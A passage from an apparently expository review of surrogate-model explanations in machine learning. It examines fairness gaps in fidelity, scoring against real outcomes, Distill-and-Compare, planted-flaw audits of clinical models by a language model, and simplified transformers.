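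The smallest group does not always get the worst surrogate. In the researchers' list of worst-served groups, the smallest group appears in six of the 16 combinations, the largest in seven, and a racial group of intermediate size in three. The worst-served group was always the smaller sex in the intensive-care data and usually the larger sex in the income data. Which group is worst served can also depend on the measure. For the income network's tree, the list gives the smaller sex, but the accuracy figures imply the larger one. The worse-served sex is 1.1 points below the overall accuracy and 3.4 points below the other sex, which is possible only if it makes up about two-thirds of the data. Presumably the list is based on AUROC.

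Unequal errors can also make a surrogate misleading about discrimination. Its demographic parity gap is off by the difference between the groups' average signed errors, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points in the three datasets with two groups. An error of this size would hardly matter for income, where the logistic regression's parity gap was 17.5 points. In intensive care, the logistic regression's gap was only 1.4 points, and the tree's was off by 1.9 points, more than the model's entire gap. A surrogate with high overall fidelity can look fairer than its model. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) had already suggested that explanations may not preserve a black box's fairness properties.

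### How firm the numbers are

Balagopalan and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and tested whether the gaps were significantly greater than zero. This test is weaker than it sounds because neither kind of gap can be negative. They seem to have applied it to the five gaps, in which case five positive values are enough for a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, even if each gap is only a tenth of a point.

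The five runs also appear to have used the same test cases. The logistic regression that predicted reoffending had an accuracy of 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.0 across runs, whereas drawing about 615 new test cases each time would have moved the accuracy by nearly two points. The reported spread therefore reflects randomness in training but not in the selection of test cases.

The second kind of chance matters most for small groups. A racial group that makes up 2% of the bar-passage data would have about 41 test cases. If true fidelity in that group is 90%, the measured figure has a standard error of 4.7 points. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which compares explanations with human reasoning, derives that the variance of a group's average is inversely proportional to the number of cases in it, and so advises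 caution about small groups. Taking the worst of several groups increases the effect of chance, because even among five groups with identical true fidelity, one will nearly always come out below the average by luck. This may explain some of the 13.5 points, though probably not most of them unless the worst-served group was tiny.

The bar-passage figures also depend on whether the black box's training data were balanced. About 95% of the students passed, and networks trained on the original data predicted a fail for less than 1%. The researchers therefore repeated the records of failing students until passes and fails were equally common in the training set. Without this step, the tree's average accuracy gap between racial groups was 3.9 points instead of 7.4, but its AUROC gap was 21.7 points instead of 5.8.

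### Causes and remedies

The researchers looked at several possible causes of the gaps in fit between groups, including the number of features in the surrogate. Trees that used fewer features sometimes had larger gaps, although for global surrogates the gap fluctuated as the number of features decreased. The researchers infer that their main results probably understate the gaps for the shorter surrogates that people often prefer to read.

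Even with sex and race left out of the models, a classifier could predict membership of the minority group from the remaining features better than chance in every dataset. The researchers then kept only features that individually carried no information about a person's sex or race (zero mutual information). For intensive care, this left ten of the 49 features, from which a classifier could barely distinguish men from women (an AUROC of 54%). The accuracy gaps between the sexes fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but a tree still had an AUROC gap of 6.6 points.

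Hidden information about sex may have caused the accuracy gaps, but the gaps could also have shrunk because a black box with ten features is easier to copy than one with 49. The additive model copied the ten-feature logistic regression almost perfectly. Testing ten features picked at random would help to separate the two explanations. The bar-passage data do not settle the question either. With the reduced features, every model predicted the same class for all students, which automatically made the gaps zero. Repeating the failing students' records prevented this, and the gaps were still below one point, but the black box predicted who would pass with an AUROC of only 62%.

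The most obvious remedy is to give every group equal weight, so Balagopalan and colleagues repeated the smaller groups' records in the surrogate's training set until all groups were the same size, then retrained the tree. This helped in some cases, such as the intensive-care network, but substantially widened the gap in others, such as the intensive-care logistic regression. One reason may be that the surrogate often fit the largest group worst, so giving the smaller groups more weight increased the gap. That can't explain the result for the intensive-care logistic regression, where the fit was already worse for the smaller sex.

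Balancing the groups in the black box's own training data was no more reliable. For the bar-passage network, it widened the gap between the tree's average fit and its fit for the worst group from 11.5 to 17.4 points.

The last remedy they tried was to make the black box fairer. They trained it against an adversary, a second network that predicts a person's group from the black box's prediction and the real outcome, so that the black box learned to predict the outcome while giving the adversary little information about the group. On bar passage, the tree's average accuracy gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the debiased network it was copying was much worse at predicting who would pass, with an AUROC of 62%, down from 83%. The network was right about 91.8% of students, less than the roughly 95% it would have got right by predicting a pass for everybody. It also still had a parity gap of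 9 points. When debiasing brought that gap close to 1 point, the network predicted a pass for over 99% of students. Any surrogate can copy such a model about equally well for every group, because the model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

The comparison with 7.4 is also a little unfair, because the researchers trained the debiased network without repeating the failing students' records. The unbalanced network is the closer baseline, and compared with it, debiasing reduced the tree's accuracy gap from 3.9 points to 0.8 and its AUROC gap from 21.7 to 7.0. Debiasing did not reduce the intensive-care network's accuracy, and the results there were modest. The additive model's accuracy gap fell from 2.2 points to 1.0 and the tree's from 2.0 to 1.6, while the tree's AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

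### The admissions simulation

Balagopalan and colleagues estimated how a fidelity gap might affect people by simulating a law-school admissions officer who sees a black box's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, along with an explanation of it. When they held average fidelity at 85% and widened the fidelity gap between men and women, the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions also grew. They calculated that, with more than 60,000 applicants a year in the United States, the unfairness of the explanations alone could lead to over 200 wrong decisions.

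No officer took part. The simulation ran on four assumed probabilities that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | 92.81% | 90% |
| Black box is wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an earlier experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with the help of LIME. The researchers chose the figures for poor explanations themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation may make people doubt a correct prediction and also alert them to a wrong one. They also assumed that low fidelity makes an explanation poor.

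The result follows from these numbers almost by arithmetic. If the black box is right with probability a, replacing a poor explanation with a good one changes the chance of a correct decision by

$$0.0281\,a - 0.0303\,(1-a).$$

When a is 0.9, this is about 0.022. At the widest gap in the simulation, fidelity is 100% for one sex and 70% for the other, so their decision accuracy differs by 0.3 × 0.022, or about 0.7 percentage points. For 30,000 applicants of each sex, that is a difference of about 200 correct decisions, in line with the published estimate. Average fidelity stays at 85%, so on these assumptions one sex gains about 100 correct decisions and the other loses about 100, compared with equal fidelity, and the total number of errors barely changes.

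This result depends entirely on the 90% figure. If officers who saw a poor explanation checked the application themselves, they might do better than 92.81%, and lower fidelity would then help the group that had it. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that they made strong assumptions and call for studies with real users.

### Audits of other kinds of explanation

The other group audits mostly concern explanations of single predictions, and they measure fidelity differently. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested six local methods on datasets about credit, school performance and reoffending. One of its measures adds a little noise to every feature except the five that the explanation ranks highest, then records how much the black box's prediction changes. A large change means that features outside the top five mattered. Fidelity by this measure differed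 significantly between groups in 11 of 36 tests, seven of them for neural networks. The other measure applies only to logistic regression, whose weights show which features matter most, and it differed significantly in 2 of 18 tests.

Dai and colleagues also measured other qualities, such as whether similar people get similar explanations. Altogether, 30 of 162 tests were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance. They ran five trials with different random splits of the data, so the results partly account for chance in who ends up in the test set. As in the other 2022 audit, the differences between groups were real but far from universal.

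Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes of fidelity gaps by applying LIME to artificial data in which they could change one thing at a time. In one experiment they varied how much the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between two groups. The feature's weight was 0.5 in both groups at the mildest setting and −1.5 in the disadvantaged group at the strongest. Fidelity gaps grew as the relationships diverged. They also grew when the training data lacked part of the disadvantaged group's range of values, and when the black box lacked a feature that affected the outcome. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

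The researchers also varied the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, but they do not name small samples among the causes that widened the gaps. If the same holds for global surrogates, it would help explain why repeating the records of small groups worked so poorly, since repeated records cannot help a simple formula express two opposite relationships at once.

More recent audits examine language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six methods that score each word's importance to five fairly small language models. Many of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Of 5,040 results, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female sentences in some quality of the explanation, and 54.8% showed a difference of considerable size. The results come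 from five runs of each of about 1,000 settings, so they are not all independent. In half of the main datasets, the model's task was to identify gender. Differences also appeared in over 80% of the runs with models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences, which suggests that the explanation methods contribute to the problem.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that language models write in prose. Withholding the protected attributes did not remove the group differences in faithfulness, much as leaving out sex and race did not make the surrogates fit all groups equally well. The two most expensive language models showed no group differences because they made hardly any mistakes. The additive models that copied logistic regressions had small gaps between groups for the same reason.

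The bar-passage network shows that a surrogate can fit some groups much worse than others, although the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The results do not show how often this happens with the surrogates that banks, hospitals and courts use, because researchers picked datasets that earlier work on fairness had used and trained their own small black boxes. In the 2022 audit of global surrogates, every shortfall in accuracy above two points came from one of the four datasets. The problem would have looked negligible without that dataset and routine with two more like it.

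## Comparing surrogates with real outcomes

Fidelity ignores the real outcome y, so researchers who want to know whether a surrogate also describes the world need to score it against y too, preferably alongside a model of the same type trained directly on y. Craven and Shavlik did this in the 1990s, and their extracted trees predicted the real labels better than directly grown trees did. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, got the opposite result with linear surrogates.

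### Linear surrogates for insurance costs and house prices

For each of three datasets, Eshbaugh trained a small neural network and a linear surrogate to copy it. The baseline was a second linear model trained on the recorded outcomes. The first dataset was artificial, with y equal to x·sin(x) plus a little noise for x between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network's R-squared for y was 0.98, while both linear models scored about zero. The surrogate's R-squared for the network's predictions was also about zero, so anyone who checked its fidelity would have known not to use it.

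On the second dataset, which records people's medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was high even though it predicted the costs less accurately than the other two models. It accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the direct linear model.

Eshbaugh argues that the network outperforms a linear model because of behaviour that the surrogate does not capture. That accounts for the drop from 0.87 to 0.78, because no linear model can express the network's curves and interactions. But the direct linear model lacks them too, so the further drop to 0.67 must have another cause.

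Some further drop was to be expected. Least squares chooses the linear formula with the smallest squared error on the outcomes, so no other linear formula can beat it on the data used for fitting. The size of the surrogate's defeat is more informative. Write d for the direct linear model. On the data used for fitting,

$$R^2(d,y) - R^2(g,y) = \frac{\overline{(g-d)^2}}{\text{Var}(y)}.$$

If the network predicted the true average cost for every combination of features, g and d would differ only by sampling noise. The gap of 0.11 therefore measures how much of the network's systematic error a linear formula can express.

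The figure of 0.11 is suspiciously large if taken literally. The network's entire squared error was only 0.13 of the variance in costs, so a linear formula would predict about 85% of that error, and correcting the network with it would raise the network's R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. A network with two hidden layers should have learned such a correction easily. The equation holds only approximately on held-out data, so part of the gap is probably due to chance in the choice of test cases or some difference in how the models were trained. It is hard to tell how much, because Eshbaugh gives one figure per model for this dataset, without a spread over repeated runs.

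A score of 0.67 is at least possible at this level of fidelity. Suppose the variance of the network's predictions is 0.87 of the variance of the costs, as it would be if the network's errors were uncorrelated with its predictions. By the triangle inequality, the surrogate's R-squared for real costs could then be as low as

$$1 - \left(\sqrt{0.13} + \sqrt{0.08 \times 0.87}\right)^2 \approx 0.61.$$

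If the network's errors had been random, the squared errors would have added, giving the surrogate an R-squared of about 0.80, close to the direct linear model's. So a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 could have been about as good as the direct model or much worse.

For the third dataset, on house prices in California, Eshbaugh trained the models only on the middle 80% of the income distribution and then tested them on the tails as well.

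| Income range | Surrogate's R-squared for the network's predictions | Network's error on real prices (RMSE) | Surrogate's error on real prices (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest range, the network's error was nearly 80% larger than in the middle range, while the surrogate's was only 17% larger. The surrogate went from clearly worse than the network to slightly better, yet its fidelity was about the same in both ranges. Detecting that the network had become unreliable therefore required the real prices. The reversal is less certain than the rise in the network's error, because the surrogate's error was only 0.086 lower and the network's error in that range has a reported spread of ±0.069.

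Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the lowest range to strongly nonlinear behaviour by the network. It could also have arisen because the network's predictions varied little among low-income homes, which would lower R-squared even if the surrogate's errors were no larger than usual. Even a fidelity of 0.65 is modest, since it leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. The experiments were small, using only networks with one or two hidden layers and linear surrogates. A tree or an additive model might have lost less.

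### Predictors built from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found much smaller losses, although they did not train surrogates. They started from methods that describe how each feature affects a black box's predictions. A partial dependence plot, for example, is made by setting one feature to the same value in every case, averaging the black box's predictions, and repeating this for other values to trace a curve. To predict a new case, Selbæk and Hammer added up the heights of the features' curves at that case's values. They fitted only a constant, so a good score could not come from further training.

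They did the same with three other methods. Accumulated local effects also builds curves from small changes in each feature. SHAP and LIME give each feature's contribution to a single prediction, so the researchers averaged these contributions over cases with similar feature values to get curves.

The following AUROC scores measure how well each predictor ranks cases by their real outcomes.

| Predictor | AUROC for real outcomes |
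|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on outcomes | 0.883 |
| Curves from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves did almost as well as an additive model trained on the outcomes, so any systematic errors in the black boxes did little harm to the curves. The comparison is broader than Eshbaugh's. Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, eight of them classification tasks to which AUROC applies, and trained four types of black box on 20 random splits of each dataset.

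Their curves lost less accuracy than Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate even though they matched the black boxes less closely. Over all 13 datasets, the R-squared for the black box's predictions averaged 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. One reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A surrogate that halves every difference between the black box's predictions keeps their order perfectly but has a poor R-squared. LIME's curves had roughly this fault, and rescaling them raised their R-squared to 0.76. The curves can also bend, unlike Eshbaugh's linear formulas. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, but a high AUROC gives little assurance to an insurer that needs the right amounts as well as the right order.

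Selbæk and Hammer think their results weigh somewhat against Rudin's advice to use readable models, since a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and the explanations convey nearly as much as the additive model does. But much of the black box's advantage over the additive model comes from interactions between features, which curves for single features do not show. Someone who wants to learn about the outcome would do at least as well to read the additive model. Even the plain linear model predicted outcomes better than the explanations from two of the four methods.

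The curves also depend on how the features are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the black box. When features are correlated, the curves average over combinations of values that rarely occur, and the proof no longer applies. On artificial data with correlations of 0.85, the unadjusted sum had an R-squared of only 0.54 for neural networks. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly for one type of black box that it dominated the averages. This omission, which they disclose, makes the averages look better.

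### Surrogates for insurance prices

In the Society of Actuaries comparison on French motor insurance, the boosted trees (XGBoost) had a similar RMSE to the generalized linear model trained on claims, but a lower mean absolute error. The surrogate's results nearly matched those of the boosted trees. The article concludes that a surrogate could combine predictive power with explainability.

This conclusion is less secure for insurance claims, because mean absolute error can favour models that predict too little when most policyholders claim nothing. Another study analysed a French motor portfolio of 677,925 policyholders, 95% of whom made no claim during the year. Suppose 5% of policyholders claim €2,000 each and the rest claim nothing. A model that correctly predicts the average of €100 for everybody has a mean absolute error of €190, while a useless model that predicts zero for everybody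 has one of €100. Their RMSEs are almost the same (€436 and €447). The boosted trees' lower absolute error may therefore mean only that they predicted lower amounts, and a surrogate trained on those predictions would share the advantage.

The surrogate and the boosted trees can also have nearly the same RMSE on real claims while disagreeing about many customers, because most of the error comes from chance in who has an accident, which no model can predict. Measuring how well the surrogate replicates the boosted trees requires comparing their predictions with each other.

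The portfolio figures come from *Model-Agnostic Interpretable and Data-driven suRRogates suited for highly regulated industries* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020), which uses a black box differently. Henckaerts et al. train boosted trees on claims, draw a partial dependence curve for each feature, and group values with similar curve heights, such as neighbouring ages. They then fit a generalized linear model with these groups to the actual claims. They use held-out claims to decide how fine the grouping should be.

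The boosted trees thus influence which policyholders share a coefficient, but the claims determine its value. If the trees overpredict for young drivers, an ordinary surrogate will copy the error, whereas this model can correct it. It can't recover a distinction that the trees missed and the grouping removed. Henckaerts and colleagues report that, on six motor portfolios, their model approximated the boosted trees better than either a linear or a tree surrogate did.

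### Distill-and-Compare

In the insurance-cost experiment, the difference between the surrogate and the direct model was a sign that something had gone wrong. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, turn the same difference into a method for finding a black box's errors. Their method needs no queries, only a dataset that contains people's features, the black box's risk scores and the real outcomes. It works as follows:

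1. Check whether the scores rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. If they do not, transform the scale until they do, so that scores and outcomes are comparable.
2. Train a transparent model to predict the scores. This "mimic model" is an ordinary global surrogate.
3. Train a second model of the same type on the real outcomes, using the same people and the same features. This is the "outcome model".
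4. For each feature, subtract its contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the mimic model.
5. Compute a confidence interval for the difference, to separate real disagreements from noise.

A surrogate copies the black box's systematic error along with the true pattern, so subtracting the outcome model from the surrogate leaves an estimate of that error. A positive difference means the black box assigns more risk to people with a given feature value than the outcomes warrant.

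Both models have to be of a type that allows one to be subtracted from the other. Tan and colleagues use additive models with one curve per feature and, where needed, terms for pairs of features. One age curve can be subtracted from another point by point, but there is no obvious way to do this with decision trees.

Transforming the scores can hide errors in the black box. Tan and colleagues assume that a sensible risk score rises steadily with the real risk and matches it, and that any departure comes from a change of population or from deliberate rescaling. If the black box actually overstates everyone's risk, the transformation removes that error before the comparison, and the method can then detect only errors that vary with people's features.

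"Distill-and-Compare" tested the method on two scores whose workings were at least partly known. The first was a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other circumstances. Trained on 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature zero. This was an easy test because the formula, like the mimic model, is additive. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said which eight the score used, and the mimic model gave importance only to those eight. The outcome model, trained on real outcomes, also gave importance to some of the others, so the score left out information that would have helped predict shootings.

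In the online lender Lending Club's loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007–2008, around the subprime crisis, than it did later. This effect was much weaker in the mimic model than in the outcome model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its scoring cautiously and lagged behind events.

Results for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, were harder to interpret. The mimic and outcome models agreed about the number of prior offences but disagreed about race, sex, and the youngest and oldest defendants. The mimic model assigned African Americans more risk than the outcomes warranted. However, it typically missed the score by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better.

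Missing features probably explain why the mimic model reproduced COMPAS scores poorly. If the black box used a feature that predicts outcomes but is absent from the data, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to err on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore tested whether the two models' errors were correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Such a correlation could also arise if both additive models lacked the same interaction, but a random forest, which can represent interactions, also reproduced the scores poorly. A shortage of data was a less likely cause, because adding 3,000 people reduced the mimic model's typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

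This limits what the difference for race can show. If COMPAS used a feature that is missing from the data and correlated with race, the mimic model would attribute part of that feature's effect to race. Tan and colleagues list other possible causes of disagreement, such as too few cases (only 0.5% of the defendants were over 70) or a black box that is deliberately simple at the extremes. They also warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. Their method finds where a score and the records disagree, but an auditor has to investigate why.

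### Conditions for learning about the world

Tan and colleagues use outcomes to check the black box, but scientists often want to use a black box to learn about outcomes. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) that much confusion comes from mixing these two purposes. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or standards, while a scientist trusts it enough to learn from it, which is reasonable only after several rounds of auditing.

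Their example is a researcher who wants to know how students' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. She has data from schools in Portugal and a neural network that predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded features. She proceeds in five steps:

1. **State the question as a quantity.** She wants the average mathematics grade among students with a given Portuguese grade.
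2. **Check that a perfect model would answer it.** The ideal network gives the average mathematics grade for every combination of features. Averaging its predictions over the students with a given Portuguese grade gives the quantity she wants.
3. **Define a calculation that works for any model.** It must give the right answer for a perfect model and nearly the right answer for a nearly perfect one.
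4. **Estimate the answer from data.** She averages the network's predictions for the students at each grade. Grades are noisy, so she also adds copies of students with their Portuguese grade moved up or down by as much as three points.
5. **Quantify the uncertainty.** Some of it comes from having a finite number of students and some from the network's own imperfections.

In the example, the researcher could be confident of the relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale. Few students had grades outside that range, so the true average there might have been far from the estimate. Most of the uncertainty came from the network. Her interval also assumes, though she cannot test this, that the training algorithm would find the ideal model on average if she repeated it on many fresh datasets.

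Freiesleben and colleagues do not include global surrogates among their examples, but their requirements are easy to apply to surrogates. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares can meet the second and third requirements when the question is which linear formula best predicts the outcome y. It can meet the second because the best linear copy of an ideal black box is also the best linear predictor of y, and the third because a small change in the black box normally changes the coefficients only a little. The structure of a surrogate tree fails the third requirement, because a tiny change in the black box's predictions can move a different feature to the top of the tree. The top split may therefore be an accident that a scientist mistakes for a fact about the world.

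The black box must also fit the outcome well, and the cases used to probe it must be realistic. An auditor may reasonably want to know what a model does with impossible combinations of features, but the answers contain no information about the world. Trepan's artificial cases are therefore better suited to auditing than to science, because some of them combine values that never occur together. A scientist also should not rely on the model outside the range of its training data, where Eshbaugh's network did badly on high-income homes.

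Fitting a surrogate to a black box's predictions is worthwhile mainly when features are easy to collect but outcomes are not, for instance because they are expensive to measure or have not happened yet. The black box can then predict the missing outcomes. If outcomes are plentiful, fitting the same type of simple model directly to them serves the same purpose without the black box's errors.

Even when all these conditions hold, the conclusion is only about association. Students with good Portuguese grades may also have good mathematics grades, but a school can't tell from this whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their mathematics. It would need an experiment or strong assumptions about causes. For example, a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect if the model is ideal and the other features satisfy the "backdoor criterion". Roughly, this means that the other features account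 for every common cause that could link the plotted feature to the outcome, and that none of them is an effect of the plotted feature.

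## Tests on models whose inner workings are known

Researchers can use real outcomes to find out that a surrogate predicts badly, but not whether it works the way the black box does. To judge whether a surrogate's structure is correct, they need an original model whose workings they know at least partly. They can build one by hand, insert something known into an existing model, or examine the inside of a network and alter its parts.

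### Planted flaws in clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, then had a language model audit those models. They trained eight models on a public trial database, using 25 facts recorded when each patient entered the trial. Four predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency. Each group of four included a logistic regression, a neural network, a boosted-tree model and an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with a few terms for pairs of features.

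From each clean model they made three flawed copies, which gave 32 models in all. Each copy returned

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x),$$

where δ is the flaw and f is on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a risk p. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 30% into about 14%. The flaws were of three kinds:

- **Subgroup:** the log-odds fall by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision.
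- **Reversal:** an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, lowers the predicted risk by as much as it raised it before.
- **Step:** the log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could run code that sent data on invented patients to a model and returned the predicted log-odds, but it could not see inside the model. It was told the three kinds of problem but not that anyone had planted them. It audited each model three times, and each time had to write a surrogate formula and list the model's problems. A program checked the replies against rules that Liu and Yang had set beforehand. For comparison, an analyst fitted a shorter formula to each model.

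In the table, a surrogate's error is the average absolute difference between its log-odds and the model's.

| Type of black box | Error of Astra's surrogates | Error of the analyst's surrogates | Audits in which Astra found the planted flaw | Problems Astra listed per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.085 | 0.155 | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
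| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |
| All | 0.126 | 0.186 | 69 of 72 | 11.8 |

Astra's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's, with an average R-squared of 0.976 against 0.959 for the model's log-odds. For a patient with a 30% risk, the typical error is about three percentage points for Astra's surrogates and four for the analyst's. Astra's surrogates were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42.

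It is unclear whether the closer match helped Astra find flaws, because Liu and Yang did not score the analyst's surrogates on flaw detection. The differences between types of model give no sign that it did. Astra copied the neural networks worst and found every flaw in them, while the only flaw it missed was in a logistic regression, the type it copied best. One flaw is too few to show that fidelity hurts, and this was the smallest of the planted reversals. (All three audits of a model always agreed, so the 69 successes are really 23 flaws out of 24.)

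The missed flaw made visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, lower the predicted risk of death. It changed the log-odds of 18% of patients by 0.58, an average of about 0.10 across all patients. If Astra's surrogates for this model had kept the clean model's effect, their error would have been about that large. But the average error over the eight logistic regressions was 0.010, so the error for any one of them was at most about 0.08. Astra therefore probably included the reversed effect in its surrogates without recognising it as a problem.

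A surrogate can also have a high R-squared while omitting a serious flaw. Liu and Yang altered the logistic regressions so that their predictions were one unit too low for two subgroups, which made up 7% and 11% of the patients. The analyst's formula had almost the same form as the regressions without this flaw, with no terms for the two subgroups. The analyst's R-squared was still at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have accepted surrogates that could not represent the flaw.

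Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), also shows that a surrogate's overall fit can differ from how well it reproduces an individual relationship. They trained neural networks on data with a planted relationship between invented laboratory values and death, then compared the relationship's strength in the network and in Astra's surrogate. Astra first had to read the weights without running any code. For one planted threshold in the smaller networks, its surrogates reproduced about 90% of the strength even though their R-squared was as low as 0.41. For an interaction in somewhat larger networks, R-squared was about 0.9, but the surrogates reproduced only 51% to 66% of the strength.

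Once Astra could run code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 trials that contained one and raised no false alarms in 21 trials that did not. Seeing the weights made no difference, which makes sense because a planted threshold affects the network's predictions, so queries can reveal it.

### Problems that were not there

On the stroke models, Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test. For subgroups and steps, the test required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, but 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, described things that the program could not find in the model.

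The lists averaged 17.3 problems for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones. When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always ranked it first, which makes the long lists easier to use, but it also ranked a problem first in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. If one model in ten had a flaw as large as the planted ones, then in 100 audits about nine lists would begin with a serious flaw and about 79 would begin with a problem reported in a sound model. An auditor can tell the two apart by querying the model again.

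A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. They point out that the comparison was uneven, because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote the script and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but it was also given the kinds of flaw to look for, so the test doesn't show what it would find without that hint.

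They also tested whether the unexpected relationships that Astra found in the clean models held in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of 601 did, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Among those that passed a check on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for relationships found by ordinary regression without a black box. Astra had described the models accurately, but much of what it described was noise the models had learned.

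### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar input

The clinical audits tested surrogates on patients from the same trial. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already tested surrogates on new kinds of input. They used small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer's attention layers determine which earlier positions in a text each position draws information from. The layers do this by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key.

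The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers found that the trained networks' inner workings resembled a human-written algorithm for this task. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the matching opening bracket.

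They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** they kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most.
- **Clusters:** they replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- **One position only:** they made each position attend only to its best match.

The researchers altered one part of the original model instead of training a separate copy, so the altered models are not surrogates in the usual sense. People use them for the same purpose, however, and fidelity is again the rate at which they agree with the original.

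A simplified version whose keys and queries had only four dimensions matched the original model's answers nearly 100% of the time on new strings with familiar patterns of nesting. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. An ordinary test on held-out data would have missed these disagreements.

The original network was also less accurate on strings with deeper nesting than any in training, getting about 75% of them right. The version with fewer dimensions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The version that attended to one position did slightly better than the original. Someone who studied only a simplified version would therefore have underestimated the network's accuracy with the first and slightly overestimated it with the second.

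Friedman and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the simplified keys, which preserved only coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These features were enough for familiar strings, but the network needed finer distinctions for unfamiliar ones. The method keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can drop a low-variance direction that matters for the prediction.

The problem also appeared in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The researchers trained them on Java and simplified one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention units in a layer). Fidelity was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap between languages was small for spaces and keywords, and largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code.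 In those cases, simplifying a single head reduced fidelity to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. All of these networks were small by current standards. Simplifying several parts at once might reduce fidelity further.

### One language model as a surrogate for another

Outsiders cannot inspect the inner workings of most commercial language models, so many researchers study open models and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) treat the open model as a surrogate for the closed one and measure how good a surrogate it is. The open model is neither simple nor trained to copy its target, but the study is relevant here because it separately measures whether the two models give the same answers and whether the same parts of the input affect those answers.

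The researchers compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four sets of questions. Most of the detailed results concern BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage. They measured agreement at several levels:

- **Predictions:** how well one model's log-odds for "yes" track the other's across questions.
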